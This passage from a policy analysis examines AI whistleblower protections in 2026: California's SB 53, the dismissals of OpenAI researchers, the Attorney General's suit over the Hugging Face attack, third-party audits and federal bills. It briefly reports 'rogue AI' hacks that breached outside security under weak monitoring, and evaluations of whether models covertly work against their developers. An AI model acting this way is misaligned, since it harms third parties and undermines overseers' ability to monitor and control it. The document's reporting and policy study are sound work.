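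The claim based on internal warnings avoids this problem because both sections allow disclosure to a superior. If Korbak could show that his warnings reached a manager, concerned a violation or a catastrophic danger, and contributed to his dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI. The findings of its internal investigation might prove that it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling information. They would be less persuasive if other staff had used disappearing messages or spoken informally to METR and kept their jobs, so the lawmakers' question about other dismissals matters legally as well as politically.

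Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, before the dismissals became public. Section 1102.5 would protect any of the three researchers, whatever their job, if they had given his office information about a suspected violation or if OpenAI had dismissed them because it suspected they had. Nobody has publicly alleged either, and the researchers' own accounts concern safety organisations and managers.

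The three responded to OpenAI with a letter and posts on X, and October press accounts do not mention a lawsuit. A court ruling would settle several doubts about the clause, but an arbitration agreement could prevent such a ruling.

### The Californian law in its first year

The Attorney General's first yearly summary of reports from covered employees is due on 1 January 2027, so the public does not yet know whether anyone has made such a report. The act does not require a public count of reports made through the companies' own anonymous channels. Evidence about the law in 2026 comes mainly from disputes that became public in other ways.

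In January, soon after the clause took effect, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that in the weeks before, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. SB 53 addresses that difficulty by shifting the burden of proof, but only after an employee has made a protected report. Harm to children from a product that broke no law would be very unlikely to meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk, so to be protected she would have had to identify a violation.

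A watchdog group alleged the following month that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the disagreement was partly about a statement in the company's published safety report. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The law's transparency duties were meant to let outsiders compare a company's documents with its conduct, as the watchdog group did here. The office would presumably have given the same answer if an OpenAI employee had reported the same suspicion to the state, so the public might not learn whether such a report had led to an investigation.

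The Hugging Face attack exposed a larger gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack, an omission Scott Wiener called a mistake. The act makes most incidents reportable only when someone has suffered physical harm. Bonta relied on older law when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law by testing powerful models without adequate security and monitoring, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

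Bonta's office said that it did not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. It encouraged anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's employees are the most likely to have it. Section 1102.5 protects any of them who come forward with a reasonable belief that the company broke the laws named in the suit, even if they are not covered employees and do not predict a catastrophe. The section's exception for trade secrets could still make them hesitate to share documents.

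A researcher who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, a small sign that the state is acquiring the expertise lab staff have doubted it has. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect early choices, including how to sort information about incidents, to shape California's handling of AI risk for years. They also think the state still has to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents, which is where employees could help most.

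### Whether staff may talk to auditors

California and New York both dropped compulsory audits from their bills in 2025. In 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Daniel Didech, a Democratic state representative, wrote the bill. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to METR's comparison of frontier AI laws (2026).

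KTVU's account of the Illinois law covers the audits but does not mention employee protections. Singer and colleagues, who describe the law as inspired by SB 53, refer to it only briefly and do not mention protections either. These omissions are only weak evidence that the law has none. In any case, the state's general Whistleblower Act has since 2025 protected good-faith reports to the authorities about illegality or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Like its counterparts in California and New York, that act is written for reports to employers and public bodies, so it is doubtful that it protects reports to an auditor hired by an AI company.

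In September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that he then ordered state agencies to speed up both laws. Auditors can read documents and test models, but employees often know which tests a team abandoned or which results were unexpected, and they need to be able to report this safely.

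In September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could see the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such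 work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but judged that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. thezvi also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

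Requiring corroboration protects the quality of the report, because an unconfirmed remark by one engineer can be wrong. But under these conditions, an employee cannot tell an assessor that management is misleading the assessor without management learning of the contact. SB 53's ban on contracts that silence covered employees does not help, because it applies only to contracts that block reports to the recipients it lists.

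Former lab staff have been more active in building audits than in any other effort of 2026. Beth Barnes went from OpenAI to METR, and Miles Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party audits of frontier AI. Their work partly substitutes for whistleblowing, since an auditor with good access can find a problem without anyone risking their job. It will remain only a partial substitute as long as companies choose the auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in the autumn that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so the labs will keep working with them.

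### Proposals in California, New York and Congress

Newsom's September executive order also convened four experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, had earlier advised OpenAI on policy. Their report, which Newsom released on 18 November, recommends that the state set safety standards, require independent testing and be able to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. It also recommends extending the whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

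Including contractors would reverse one of the late cuts to SB 53, and covering former employees would remove the doubt over exit agreements, at least for reports to officials. Two other recommendations would require companies to disclose more kinds of incident and to disclose critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which would give employees more violations to report.

CalMatters' summary does not mention extending the clause to staff outside safety work, lowering the catastrophic threshold, or letting employees report to independent experts. Unless the eventual bill went further, Korbak and Balesni would gain no new protection for their conversations with METR.

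The experts' suggestions require legislation. Lawmakers could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, also called on the governor and the Legislature to act immediately.

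OpenAI had asked for its own changes in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. The company's published request dealt with monitoring and cybersecurity, and Engadget did not report any proposal about employees. The change would still help them. Two people reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, but that failure may not have broken any specific rule. If the law required monitoring, any employee could report the same failure as a violation.

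New York's attorney general has asked AI workers to send in confidential complaints. Section 740 already protects reports to the office, but it normally requires employees to try to tell a supervisor first, even if their complaint is confidential. Someone who went straight to the state could therefore lose protection if the employer later found out.

A federal law would matter most to people outside California and New York. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, and reports of security failures that could let someone steal the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Unlike SB 53, the bill would not require a forecast of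 50 casualties or limit protection to employees in safety jobs. It would also bar companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes into arbitration.

Under that standard, Korbak's internal warnings would be much more likely to be protected, because he would only need to persuade a court that the loss of monitoring posed a real and identifiable danger. His conversations with METR would be protected only if the final text covered disclosures to a private evaluator.

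Sayidali and colleagues began their argument for federal protection with Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and the June 2024 letter, so much of the case still rests on the former employees' experience. Koch, who co-wrote the article, had also worked on drafting. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide published in July, Ganz and Koch (2026) made recommendations on seven subjects, including who should be protected, which channels they should be able to use and what the receiving agencies should have to do.

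In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections, including for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. In September, supporters also tried to pass the protections by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but lets any one senator block the measure.
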